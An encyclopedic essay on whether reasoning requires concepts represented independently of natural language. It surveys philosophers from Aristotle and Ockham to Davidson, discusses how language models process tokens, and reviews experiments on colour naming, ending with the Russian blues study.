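# Concepts and words in thought: whether reasoning requires meaning to be represented independently of natural language

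## What separates a concept from a word

Concepts are the parts from which people build thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and can reuse either one in a thought about penguins or kites. Words are sounds, signs or marks that belong to a particular language, such as "bird" in English or "oiseau" in French. Philosophers have argued about how the two are related since antiquity, and psychologists, linguists and computer scientists now do too. The main question is whether people think in the sentences of a natural language or in some other form that they then put into words.

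Everyday experience seems to support the view that people think in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people headphones that beeped at random moments and asked them to note what was in their minds each time. The philosopher Carruthers reports in *The cognitive functions of language* that all the subjects without schizophrenia described some inner speech, the experience of silently talking to oneself. One person reported it in 7 per cent of the sampled moments and another in 80 per cent, and most reported it in more than half. The samples were small, and Carruthers allows that people may report words because they already believe that thought comes in words. Even accurate reports would not show whether inner speech is the thinking itself or a commentary on it.

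Whether thinking needs language matters most for people who have no words or have lost them. If it does, a six-month-old baby has no real thoughts about the toy that rolled under the sofa, and a patient who cannot speak after a stroke may also be unable to weigh up a treatment. If it doesn't, both may have many thoughts they cannot put into words. The question matters less for speakers of different languages. When a language lacks a word, its speakers may lack the thought, or they may only need longer to express it.

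### Where words and concepts come apart

The word "bank" can mean the side of a river or a business that holds money. Nobody who knows both meanings confuses the two, so one word expresses two concepts. "School" is less clear-cut because its meanings, a building and an institution, are related. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words like "bank" slow readers while they settle on a meaning, but words like "school" do not.

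Two words can also share one meaning, as "sofa" and "couch" do for many English speakers. But words that name the same thing don't always share a meaning. Margolis and Laurence (2023) illustrate this in *Concepts* with George Orwell and Eric Blair, who were the same man: a reader can learn something from hearing that Orwell was Blair, but not from hearing that Orwell was Orwell. A reader who doesn't yet know that Orwell was Blair has two concepts of one person.

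Some concepts have no word. A person who is moving house may sort belongings into things to sell at a garage sale and things to keep. English has a phrase for the first pile but no single word, and the sorting can begin before anyone thinks of the phrase. Even when a word exists, brain damage can make it unavailable. People with anomia cannot name an object in front of them, though they still understand what it is and what it is for.

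Conversely, a person can know a word but have little understanding of it. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that all he associated with "elm" was a common deciduous tree. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Young children depend on it even more heavily. Many can recite a string of number words long before they know how many things each word stands for (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025, *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*). Adults also differ in what they mean by the same word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, collected judgements about how similar various things are and what features they have, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to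 thirty variants of meaning. Their participants tended to assume wrongly that other people shared their meanings.

A concept is a reusable component of thought that lets a thinker sort, infer about or refer to something, whether or not a word expresses it. The component must be reusable because sorting alone does not make a concept. English speakers, for example, hear r and l as different categories of sound, but most of them never use the category "r" in deliberate thinking. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, so that someone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim can also form the false thought that fish fly.

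Some philosophers distinguish a concept from the information a person stores under it, which they call a conception. Putnam wrote that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. In these terms, he had two concepts, one for each kind of tree, but the same thin conception of both.

### Content and format

Content is what a representation is about. Format is the kind of code that carries the content, such as a sentence, an image or a list of numbers. The number twenty-four can appear as a spoken word, as the digits 24, or as a position on an imagined number line. The number line gives the quantity only roughly, so changing the format can lose some content.

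Psychologists disagree about how the mind converts between number words, digits and the number line. In the triple code model, one of several that Göbel and colleagues review, these formats connect directly, so a person can turn a spoken number into digits without an intermediate code. In the single semantic route model, the mind first converts every format into one abstract code, roughly "two tens and four ones", and does arithmetic in that code. The larger dispute is similarly about whether different ways of expressing a meaning share a neutral representation. The abstract code in the single semantic route model still counts in tens, so a code can be independent of any one language and yet depend on a human convention.

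One person can also do the same kind of sum in different formats. Skilled abacus users often calculate by picturing an abacus and moving its beads. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a woman who temporarily lost this ability after a stroke and calculated in words instead. As her mental abacus returned, her brain activity during mental arithmetic shifted from language-related areas towards visual and spatial areas, which matched her own account of how she was calculating. She is only one patient, but her case illustrates how the format of a calculation can change while its content stays the same.

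Format also limits what a thinker can easily represent. A map can show where a bridge is, but it has no obvious way to show that either the bridge is closed or the ferry is late, and the negation of a map is not another map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* includes this as a problem for theories on which all thought resembles maps or pictures. It is one reason some philosophers propose a language of thought, or Mentalese, which is an inner code that has sentence-like structure but is not a natural language. A thought can therefore be independent of English and still have a structure similar to that of an English sentence.

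### What gives a concept its content

On causal accounts, one of three common kinds, a concept is about elms because it has the right causal connection to elms and not to beeches. A person can therefore have many false beliefs about elms and still be thinking about elms.

On inferential accounts, a concept gets its content from its role in reasoning, so part of having the concept of a whale is being ready to conclude that a whale is a mammal. The standard objection is that no two people draw all the same inferences, which makes it hard to see how they could share a concept.

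On ability accounts, having the concept of a cat means being able to do things such as tell cats from other animals and draw some conclusions about them, and it requires no inner symbol for cats. Critics answer that these abilities do not explain how people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts from familiar parts.

The choice of theory affects what counts as evidence that someone has a concept. If a man believes that arthritis, a disease of the joints, can occur in muscles, a causal theorist can say that he has the ordinary concept and a mistaken belief, while a strict inferential theorist may say that he has a slightly different concept. Theorists can also disagree about an infant who sorts animals correctly but draws few conclusions about them. An ability theorist may regard the sorting as part of having the concept, while someone who thinks concepts are inner representations will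 see it only as a sign that the infant has one.

### Three claims about language and thought

People who say that thought depends on language may mean any of three things. The medium claim is that thinking, or some kind of thinking, is done in sentences of a natural language. The acquisition claim is that people can acquire some concepts only with the help of language, even if they later use them without it. The influence claim is that the language people know or are using changes how they perceive, remember or reason.

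Exact number concepts, which let someone tell 24 things from 25 without guessing, show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a girl could have acquired these concepts only by learning to count in words. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) defend a view close to this in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, though other researchers still dispute the role of language. The girl might later learn mental abacus and stop using words for arithmetic. Experiments with children in India, reported in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2011), suggest that this is possible, because verbal interference did relatively little to disrupt practised users' calculations. The acquisition claim would then be true of the girl's number concepts, even though the medium claim would be false of her arithmetic. If her imagined beads moved in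 the same way whether she had first learned to count in Hindi or Tamil, the influence claim would also be false.

Suppose a boy does every sum by silently reciting number words and cannot do sums when something blocks the words. The medium claim is true of his arithmetic, but the acquisition claim may still be false, because he might have learned exact number from some other set of symbols. Young, a staff writer at the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, gives the example of abacus counters, which can represent very large numbers without words. The influence claim is false of the boy if he would have reached the same answers, at the same speed and with the same mistakes, by reciting in Mandarin instead of German.

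German also offers a case in which language may influence how children handle numbers without being necessary for numerical thought. Its word for 24, "vierundzwanzig", puts the four before the twenty. Children who speak German or Dutch, which share this pattern, often write 42 when they hear the word for 24. Göbel and colleagues report that such reversals make up as many as half of these children's errors in turning spoken numbers into digits. Word order could cause the reversals during that conversion even if children can acquire concepts of exact number without language and do their arithmetic in a wordless code.

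The word "must" has different meanings in the medium and acquisition claims. In the medium claim, it means that a thought does not occur at a given moment without the sentence. Carruthers excludes cases where language only assists thought. Someone may mutter the steps of a long sum to remember them, for example, while carrying out each step in another code. In the acquisition claim, "must" means that a person needed language to acquire a concept. Nobody deprived of language would in practice arrive at the concepts of an electron or of DNA, which took generations of scientists to work out, but it does not follow that a physicist thinks about electrons in English. The influence claim does not require "must", because it holds only that a language may make a certain thought quicker or a certain mistake more likely.

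The claim that thought requires language also varies in strength. Some philosophers hold that thought without language is impossible in principle, for any creature. Others say only that human minds happen to do some of their thinking in language. A single animal that had thoughts but no language would refute only the first position.

### From tokens to activations

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It cuts its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand, learned during training. The lists then pass through a series of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer updates the list at every position by mixing in information from the lists at earlier positions and then doing further arithmetic on the result. The list computed at one layer for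 one token position is called an activation. If "bank" is a single token, it starts with the same list in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", but after a few layers the two activations differ because one contains information from "river" and the other from "savings". The model uses the final activation at the last position to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next.

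The question about people has a close counterpart in language models, because tokens are words or parts of words and activations are not. Anyone with full access to a model can copy out every number in an activation, which gives its format completely, but the numbers are not labeled with their content. If a researcher labels a pattern in them "bank", the label may be ambiguous in the way the word is, or it may be the nearest English word for a category that English does not name. It is also uncertain whether the reasoning a model writes out before its answer is the medium of its reasoning or a commentary alongside it.

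Accounts of content also differ in how they apply to language models. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with elms and is connected to them through what people have written, much as Putnam was connected to them through people who could recognise the tree. An inferential theorist can look instead at how the model uses the word "elm" alongside other words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts treats the success of language models as some support for the idea that speakers broadly share such patterns of use, while leaving open whether the models understand anything.

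## Mental language and public language: philosophers from Aristotle to Davidson

Aristotle's account of language helps explain how people who speak different languages can hold the same belief. In *On Interpretation*, he wrote that written words are symbols of spoken words, and spoken words are symbols of mental experiences. Speech and writing vary from one people to another, but he held that the mental experiences are the same for everyone because they are likenesses of things that are the same for everyone. He did not say there that these likenesses form a language. Plato had described thought as the soul's dialogue with itself, but that dialogue could be in a spoken language such as Greek.

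Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, made the separation explicit in the early fifth century. In *De Trinitate* (*On the Trinity*), he wrote that before people say what they know, they form a word in the heart that is "neither Greek nor Latin". This word comes before even the imagined sound of a spoken one, so it is not inner speech. Augustine called the spoken word a sign of the inner one and thought that the inner one better deserved to be called a word. Meier-Oeser (2004), in *Mental Language and Mental Representation in Late Scholastic Logic*, points out the paradox of using the vocabulary of language for something that belongs to no language. Augustine wanted an analogy for the divine Word of John's Gospel, so he didn't need to explain how inner words might combine into sentences.

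### Ockham's mental grammar

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan, worked out a grammar for thought some nine hundred years later. His *Summa Logicae* (about 1323) divides terms into written, spoken and mental ones, and the mental terms are concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* explains that, in his account, written words get their meaning from spoken words, which get theirs from concepts. Words are linked to concepts by convention, so English speakers could agree to call dogs "cats". They could not agree to change what their concept of a dog is about, because Ockham held that a concept signifies things by nature, through some kind of similarity to them. "Dog" and the Latin "canis" are synonyms because they express one concept, and a word is ambiguous when it expresses several.

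Ockham held that concepts combine into mental sentences, and he decided which features of Latin grammar these sentences have by asking whether a feature could affect a sentence's truth. Mental sentences have number, because "man is an animal" is true and "man is animals" is false. They also have case, because "a man is a man" is true but "a man is a man's" is false if nobody owns anyone else. They don't have gender, because the genders of the words in a grammatical sentence have no effect on whether it is true. "Homo est alba", which uses a feminine adjective in place of the masculine one in "homo est albus" ("a man is white"), is merely ungrammatical.

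In Ockham's account, mental nouns have number and case but no gender, and they don't fall into declensions. Mental verbs have mood, tense, person, number and voice, but no conjugations. They need voice because "Socrates loves" and "Socrates is loved" can differ in truth. Ockham kept adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions because nouns and verbs alone cannot express everything. He doubted that thought needs participles, since "is running" means the same as "runs", and he had a similar doubt about pronouns.

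In 1957 the British philosopher Peter Geach objected that Ockham had merely copied Latin grammar into the mind and then used the copy to explain the Latin. *Synonymy and Equivocation in Ockham's Mental Language* (Spade, 1980) defends part of the theory but shows why the objection is serious. English marks who loves whom by word order, and Latin marks it by case endings. A mental language with every feature that affects truth in any language would have both devices, though it needs only one, while a mental language with only the features that all languages share might have neither. Saying that mental language marks the difference somehow doesn't describe its grammar. Spade accepts only the negative half of Ockham's rule, which excludes from mental language any grammatical feature that doesn't affect truth.

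Scholars still dispute whether the mental language contains synonyms. Ockham wrote that spoken synonyms exist for ornament and do not each have a separate concept. Spade adds an argument from Ockham's definition of synonyms as expressions that signify the same things in the same ways. Spade takes this to mean that two synonymous mental expressions would consist of the same concepts in the same arrangement, and so would be one expression.

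Chalmers (1999), in *Is there synonymy in Ockham's mental language?*, replies that this rules out mental synonyms by definition. The inner expressions "man whose pet is a cat or a dog" and "man whose pet is a cat or man whose pet is a dog" mean the same but differ in structure, and a language that lets its parts combine freely will produce both. It might also be efficient for the mind to replace a long expression such as "man who cuts cloth and makes suits" with a single term. If Chalmers is right, even a thinker who uses no natural language may have several inner sentences for the same content.

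Ockham held that thought cannot be ambiguous in the way "bank" is. A word has two meanings when people attach it to two concepts, but concepts don't get their meanings by being attached to anything. He did allow a purely mental sentence to have both readings of "Man is a species", which is true if "man" stands for the concept and false if it stands for individual men. Spade thinks Ockham should have ruled out this ambiguity too. When a speaker says something ambiguous, the thought behind the words settles what the speaker meant, but a thought has no further thought behind it to settle what it means.

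Some of Ockham's contemporaries rejected mental language altogether. William Crathorn argued that a concept of colour in general would have to resemble both black and white, which seemed absurd. According to Meier-Oeser, he concluded that people think about colour in general using a mental likeness of the word "colour". This is an early version of the medium claim, limited to general thoughts.

Gregory of Rimini objected to the idea that mental sentences have parts. "Every white thing is a being" is true and "every being is white" is false, yet both contain the same concepts. Word order distinguishes them in speech, but Gregory thought that an indivisible mind could have no such order, so a mental sentence had to be a single act. By the seventeenth century most scholastic philosophers agreed with him. Their view avoids the problem of order, but it makes it hard to explain how someone who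 can think that birds fly can reuse the concept of flying in a thought about kites.

### Ideas, languages and thoughts

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) returned to something like Aristotle's view, without the mental grammar. Locke held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, and that conversation succeeds when the hearer has similar ideas. The British empiricists, beginning with Locke, mostly described ideas as if they were images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they said little about how simple ideas combine into complex ones, and logical structure played no significant part in their accounts.

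Although Locke held that ideas come before words, he accepted that some concepts depend on words to last. He thought that most people put words in the place of ideas when they reason about anything complicated. He also compared a name to a knot that ties a bundle of ideas together, and thought that people would hardly keep the bundle together without it. His example was the Latin "triumphus", which gathers up the many parts of a Roman victory parade.

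Johann Gottfried Herder, a German philosopher, gave language a larger role in his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772). He imagined a human being who meets a sheep, notices its bleating among many other impressions, and later recognises the sheep by that mark. For Herder the mark is already a word, even if the person never says it aloud. But an unspoken mark that one person uses to recognise sheep looks more like a concept than like a word of German. Herder's example supports the view that thinking needs some way of picking things out, a view Locke could have accepted.

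In a work published in 1836, after his death, the Prussian statesman and linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt called language the formative organ of thought, by which he meant actual languages. He argued that a thought becomes definite when a person puts it into sounds and hears them as something outside the mind. He also held that each language contains its own view of the world, which speakers can leave only by entering that of another language. Either idea could be true without the other. People might need a language to form definite thoughts even if any language would serve equally well, and a language might influence thoughts that they could have formed without it. Humboldt supported his ideas by comparing languages, but he gave no way to tell whether their speakers also thought differently.

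The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in "The Thought" (1918) that thoughts are not private ideas. If Pythagoras's theorem were an idea in each person's mind, he reasoned, there would be one theorem for each person and no two people could disagree about it. He held that a thought is what a sentence expresses. It is true or false whether or not anyone thinks it, and several people can grasp the same one. His account concerns the content of thought and leaves open the format in which people think. In a late manuscript he added that human beings need a sentence to think a thought consciously. He attributed this to human nature and saw no contradiction in beings who could grasp the same thoughts without words.

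### Silent speech

The American psychologist John B. Watson wanted psychology to study only observable behaviour. From 1913 he proposed that thinking consists largely of speech too faint to hear, produced by tiny movements of the larynx and tongue. This version of the medium claim is unusually testable. In the early 1930s the physiologist Edmund Jacobson recorded faint electrical activity in the tongue and lips of people who were imagining speech, but the muscle activity might have been a side effect of the thinking.

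Curare, a plant poison used on arrows in South America, offered a way to find out, because it stops nerves from moving muscles. Some doctors thought that it also dulled the mind, but the anaesthetist Scott Smith feared that patients given curare for surgery without a sedative might be awake. *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the podcast The Curious Clinicians, recounts how he tested the drug on himself. At 2:11 p.m. on 10 January 1946, his colleagues began to give him a purified extract. They recorded his brain waves to confirm that he was awake and stood ready to take over his breathing. He answered questions with small movements until he could not move at all. After he recovered, he described what people had said and done around him while he was paralysed. Smith and three colleagues published the result in 1947.

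Smith kept thinking after his speech muscles stopped moving, so thinking cannot be movement in those muscles. One subject is enough to refute a claim that strong. The experiment does not refute the rest of the medium claim, because the brain can produce inner speech without moving the tongue, and Smith may have talked silently to himself throughout. It also does not test the acquisition claim, since Smith had known English for decades. He gave evidence mainly of perceiving, understanding and remembering, which might depend less on words than a long argument does.

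The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had already offered a different account of silent speech in *Thinking and Speech* (1934), better known in English as *Thought and Language*. Children first use speech with other people. At about three they begin to talk aloud to themselves, often as they play, and by school age this talk has mostly gone silent. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had regarded talking to oneself as a sign of immaturity that fades as children learn to take account of others. Vygotsky thought that children were learning to direct their own actions with speech, as adults had first used speech to direct them, and that this talk became inner speech.

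Vygotsky tested his account against Piaget's by making tasks harder, for example by leaving out a pencil that a child needed for a drawing. The children's talk to themselves almost doubled, which suggests that they used it to deal with problems. When he placed children among others who were deaf or who spoke a foreign language, such talk fell sharply and in most cases disappeared. Vygotsky's account explained this fall, as Piaget's did not, by proposing that the children had not yet fully separated talking to themselves from talking to others. In one observation, a boy's pencil snapped as he drew a tram. He muttered "It's broken", which led him to change his plan, pick up some paints and draw a tram that had been in an accident.

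Vygotsky distinguished thought from speech. He held that the two have separate origins, that infants solve practical problems before they talk, and that thought and speech join at about the age of two. On his account, inner speech omits whatever the thinker already knows, above all the subject, so a single word may stand for a whole statement. The more inner speech is shortened in this way, the less of the thought its words can express, and something else must supply the rest.

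### Thought and public rules

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein opened his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions* in which Augustine describes learning to speak by working out which objects adults were naming. Wittgenstein objected that this treats the child as a visitor to a foreign country, who already has a language and lacks only the local one. He held that meaning depends on use, and that when people think in language, no separate meanings need pass through their minds alongside the words.

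Wittgenstein tied meaning to public practice mainly because he thought a purely private word could not be used correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a woman writes "S" in a diary whenever she has a certain sensation, and nothing outside her mind bears on whether it is the same sensation. If she thinks she has used "S" correctly, she has no way to find out that she hasn't. Whatever seems right to her will be right, so he concluded that talk of "right" makes no sense here. Following a rule has to differ from thinking one is following it, and he found that difference in customs, training and correction.

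The British philosopher A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that checking has to end somewhere. A person who asks a neighbour whether she has used a word correctly must still rely on her own judgement to recognise the neighbour's answer. If she can trust her judgement for this, it is not obvious why she could never trust it about "S". And unlike the diarist, a man alone on an island who uses a private mark for poisonous berries will discover his mistakes by falling ill. So Wittgenstein's argument creates difficulties for words whose use nothing could ever correct, but it doesn't show that every thinker needs a community.

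Wittgenstein also discussed a report that the psychologist William James published about a deaf man named Ballard, who said that before he had any language, he had wondered where the world came from. Wittgenstein asked how Ballard could be sure he had correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. The question is a good reason not to settle the matter by memory, since a person who now has words may read them back into an earlier state of mind, but it does not prove that Ballard had no such thoughts.

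Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, explained how talk of inner thoughts could be a product of public language. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) he imagined ancestors who could describe objects and behaviour but had no words for thoughts. A genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when silent. He proposes that silent inner events, modelled on spoken sentences, cause both their actions and their speech. Jones's neighbours learn to apply his theory to each other, and finally to report their own thoughts without observing their own behaviour. In this account the concept of a thought depends on the concept of speech, although thoughts may still cause speech.

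Sellars also argued that concepts are linguistic. A parrot that learns to say "green" when it sees something green does not thereby have the concept. To have it, a speaker must know what follows from calling something green and what would count against it, and people learn these connections as rules of a language. This raises a regress, since a child who had to understand the rules to learn them would already need a language. Sellars answered that adults, who know the rules, train the child to conform to them before the child understands them. This answer works for learning to speak, but it leaves open whether a creature could have useful inferential connections among its inner states without training. Sellars later allowed that animals have simpler representational systems.

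### Davidson's argument that thought requires talk

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, drew a more sweeping conclusion in "Thought and Talk" (1975). His argument has four steps:

1. A creature can have thoughts of any kind only if it has many beliefs.
2. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It can have the concept of belief only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken.
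4. It can understand this only if it interprets the speech of others.

It follows that a creature that interprets nobody's speech has no thoughts. But Davidson did not conclude that people think in sentences, since a speaker might have many wordless thoughts. He held that neither thought nor language explains the other. His position therefore differs from the medium claim, and it goes beyond the acquisition claim because it covers every concept and every possible thinker.

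Davidson argued that having a thought requires many beliefs, and gave the example of someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded. Such a person must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a lasting physical object, and much else, or there would be no reason to say that the thought was about a gun. Critics can accept this and still credit simpler creatures with simpler thoughts. A dog that barks up an oak tree knows nothing about roots or timber, and surely does not think of the tree as an oak, but it may connect the tree with climbing, shade and cats. Davidson gave no fixed list of beliefs that a thinker must have, so it is hard to see why a creature with only a few connected beliefs could not have thoughts.

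More critics have attacked Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief. He defended it in "Rational Animals" (1982) by describing a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find none. Davidson argued that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must have a belief about his beliefs. The American philosopher John Searle answered with the example of a dog that barks up a tree until it sees the cat run into the next garden, and then runs there too. The dog has corrected a belief about the cat without needing any belief about that belief.

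Tyler Burge generalized this reply to Davidson in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). A visual system can track an object's size as the object moves away, and can get the size wrong, even though the animal has no idea what makes perception accurate. An animal can therefore make mistakes without understanding that it can. Davidson may still be right that reflective surprise requires thoughts about thoughts, but then his example concerns only reflective thinkers.

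The link between the concept of belief and the possibility of error is harder to dispute, because someone who could not conceive of a false belief would seem to lack the concept. But children may acquire it in stages. In 1994, the psychologist Josef Perner and colleagues proposed that some young children have a cruder notion, "prelief", which does not separate believing something from pretending it. If so, a child who does not yet understand how a belief can be false could still use prelief to explain what people do.

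Davidson brought in speech because an interpreter constantly has to decide whether a speaker is mistaken or uses a word differently, as when a neighbour points at a donkey and says "There's a horse". Nobody can decide this without distinguishing what is true from what the speaker believes. This explains how people could learn the distinction by talking, but it does not show that they could learn it only that way. A person might learn it from a stick that looks bent in water and feels straight, or by watching someone search in the wrong place. In "Rational Animals" Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove that communication was the only route, though he could think of no other. Without that proof, the argument does not establish its conclusion, even for readers who accept its earlier steps.

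### Language for some kinds of thinking

José Luis Bermúdez kept Davidson's connection between language and reflection but dropped the claim that all belief involves reflection. In *Thinking without Words* (2003) he argued that creatures without language have beliefs and reason about their surroundings. They can manage something like negation by treating presence and absence as opposites, as when they infer that the gazelle is absent if the lion is at the waterhole. But he argued that they cannot think about thoughts. To ask whether one thought supports another, a thinker must consider both, and Bermúdez held that only a sentence of a public language can present a thought to consciousness in that way. A defender of Mentalese will ask why an inner sentence could not do the same. Bermúdez replied that such sentences, if they exist, operate below the level of consciousness. His argument therefore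 depends on whether reasoning about reasons has to be conscious.

Daniel Dennett had made a related distinction between beliefs and opinions. An animal can have beliefs, in that its behaviour makes sense in the light of them. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, which only a language user can make. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett suggested that talking to oneself began as a way for one part of the brain to get information from another, as when a person asks a question aloud and is surprised to know the answer. The habit then gave a brain that does many things at once a way to work one step at a time.

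The British philosopher Andy Clark compares language to a tool that the brain can use without working in the same format. A shopping list extends memory, and a label turns a complicated pattern into a single object that the thinker can compare with others. In "Magic Words" (1998), Clark compares some uses of language to a mangrove. Trees normally need land to grow on, but a mangrove's roots trap mud and create the island beneath it. Similarly, a sentence can come first and provide the basis for a new thought. If Clark is right, losing language would make some thinking harder or impossible in practice, even if the brain's own code is quite unlike a sentence.

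Carruthers proposes that the mind contains specialised systems for such things as geometry and colour, and that sentences of natural language combine their outputs. A thought such as "the toy is to the left of the blue wall" would then consist partly of a sentence. In a 1999 study by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, disoriented adults often failed to combine a room's shape with the colour of a wall while they repeated a stream of speech. Repeating a rhythm had less effect. In later work, adults did better under the same verbal load when the experimenters told them more about the task, which makes it less likely that the sentence itself combines the information.

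Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, rejects the usual assumption that language exists mainly for communication. Asoulin (2016), in *Language as an instrument of thought*, defends Chomsky's alternative and distinguishes two versions of it. The weak version is that people use language mainly to express thoughts they already have, and the stronger one is that language gives some thoughts their structure. Asoulin uses "language" to mean the inner mechanism that builds phrases within phrases, not a particular language such as English or Italian. He accepts that animals think and that speakers of any language can think the same things. But animals seem unable to combine thoughts without limit, an ability he attributes to this mechanism. He also argues that the mechanism's computations are efficient even where this makes sentences harder to understand, which would be odd if its main purpose were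 communication. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that natural selection shaped language for communicating complex statements. Asoulin replies that the reason a structure survives need not explain what the structure is.

Chomsky has not always said how closely language and thought are connected. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, quotes a 2007 passage in which Chomsky finds the arguments for a separate language of thought uncompelling. In 2015 Chomsky called language "essentially an instrument of thought" without saying the two are the same, but later in the same work he wrote that the inner language provides a language of thought.

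The standard objections to identifying mental language with natural language are that natural languages are learned, varied and public, and that their sentences are often ambiguous. Dupre answers that all this may be true only of the process that turns inner structures into speech. Many linguists now assign even word order to that process. Chomsky's inner language would then resemble Ockham's mental language more than spoken English. Its nested phrases would also provide an answer to Gregory of Rimini, because they can distinguish a subject from a predicate without putting either first.

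Dupre considers some evidence that thought follows grammar closely. English speakers can say both "Anton broke the bed" and "the bed broke", but although they can say "Anton made the bed", they can't say "the bed made", which seems to express no complete thought. Yet anyone can think that somebody made the bed, and "the bed got made" expresses that thought, so the example may show only how English speakers use "make". Dupre's own challenge to identifying thought with grammar comes from sentences such as "the child seems sleeping", which are ungrammatical but easy to understand. If people grasp a thought from a sentence that the grammar cannot produce, that thought may not be a product of the grammar. A defender can answer that listeners silently repair the sentence and think "the child seems to be sleeping". Dupre finds that replies of this kind deal with many such cases, though some are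 harder to explain away.

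## Experiments on whether a speaker's language changes thought, from Whorf onward

Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American fire-prevention engineer who studied linguistics with Edward Sapir at Yale, took up Humboldt's idea that each language contains its own view of the world. In the 1930s he worked on Hopi, a language of north-eastern Arizona, and concluded that it had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time. He inferred that Hopi speakers did not think of time as a flow that carries everything along at the same rate. English speakers say "ten days" as if the days were ten objects in a row. According to Whorf, a Hopi speaker would say that people stayed until the eleventh day, as though one day kept coming back.

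The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later spent four years studying how Hopi speakers talk about space and time. His *Hopi Time* (1983) documents words for days, months and seasons, ways of saying "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and a verb ending for the future. Whorf's defenders answer that he never denied that the Hopi could say when things happen, only that they treat time as a substance that comes in lengths. But even if Whorf was right about the grammar, he inferred how the Hopi thought from how they talked and, like Humboldt, had no separate measure of thought.

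Later writers drew two theses from Whorf. The weak version, which is the influence claim, is that a language biases its speakers towards some thoughts and distinctions. The strong version is that a language fixes what its speakers can think. This goes beyond the acquisition claim, because it makes each particular language a limit on its speakers. Li and Gleitman, in *Turning the tables* (2002), quote passages from Whorf that support both readings. He wrote that language and culture constantly influence each other, but also that language is the more "autocratic" of the two. Davidson pointed out in 1974 that Whorf had used English to explain the Hopi view that English supposedly could not express, which is awkward for the strong version.

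### Colour names and colour memory

Colour let psychologists measure thinking separately from talking. Shades vary continuously, languages divide them in different places, and an instrument can measure how far apart two shades are. In 1954 Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg asked English speakers to name a set of colours, and asked others to look at colours and then find them on a large chart. People were better at recognising colours with short names that speakers agreed on. The advantage grew when they had to remember several colours for longer.

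Brent Berlin and Paul Kay then argued that languages differ less in their colour words than they seem to. They showed 329 colour chips to speakers of various languages and added published vocabularies from 78 more, according to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969) they reported that almost all these languages drew their basic colour words from the same eleven categories. Languages also seemed to add the words in a partly fixed order, first separating dark colours from light ones and then adding a term for red. If human vision largely determines where the categories fall, a speaker's language can do less to change them.

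Later fieldwork weakened that conclusion. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, divide colours differently from English speakers. When they had to pick out a colour they had just seen from a pair, they did better if the two colours had different names in Berinmo. English speakers did better if the two had different names in English. Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, explain such results by treating memory as inference. A person who remembers a shade imprecisely fills in the memory with what is typical of the colour category. The remembered shade shifts towards the category's centre, so two shades on either side of a boundary are remembered as more different than they were. On this account, language affects how people remember the shade but may not affect how they see it.

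The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed most such findings as banal. He argued that people who remember both an image and a word have two fallible records, so they will do better than people with one. He also argued that when an experimenter asks which colours "go together" without further guidance, a shared name is as good a reason as any to group them.

### Russian blues

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed an experiment to meet these objections. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must call a lighter blue "goluboy" and a darker one "siniy". Participants in the Boston area saw one coloured square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower two matched it exactly. The task had a correct answer, and it required little memory because all three squares stayed in view.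 The analysis covered 21 Russian and 21 English speakers.

The experimenters used twenty shades of blue and found each person's own boundary between light and dark. They then compared trials in which the two lower squares fell on the same side of that boundary with trials in which they did not. In some blocks participants also silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which kept their inner speech busy. In others they held a pattern of shaded squares in mind. The two extra tasks were about equally hard when people did them alone. For the more similar pairs of blues, the average response times in milliseconds were:

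| Extra task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Shaded pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Without an extra task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different Russian names. The pattern task left most of this advantage in place, but the digit task removed it. Russian speakers showed no advantage for blues that differed more in shade, and English speakers showed none in any condition.

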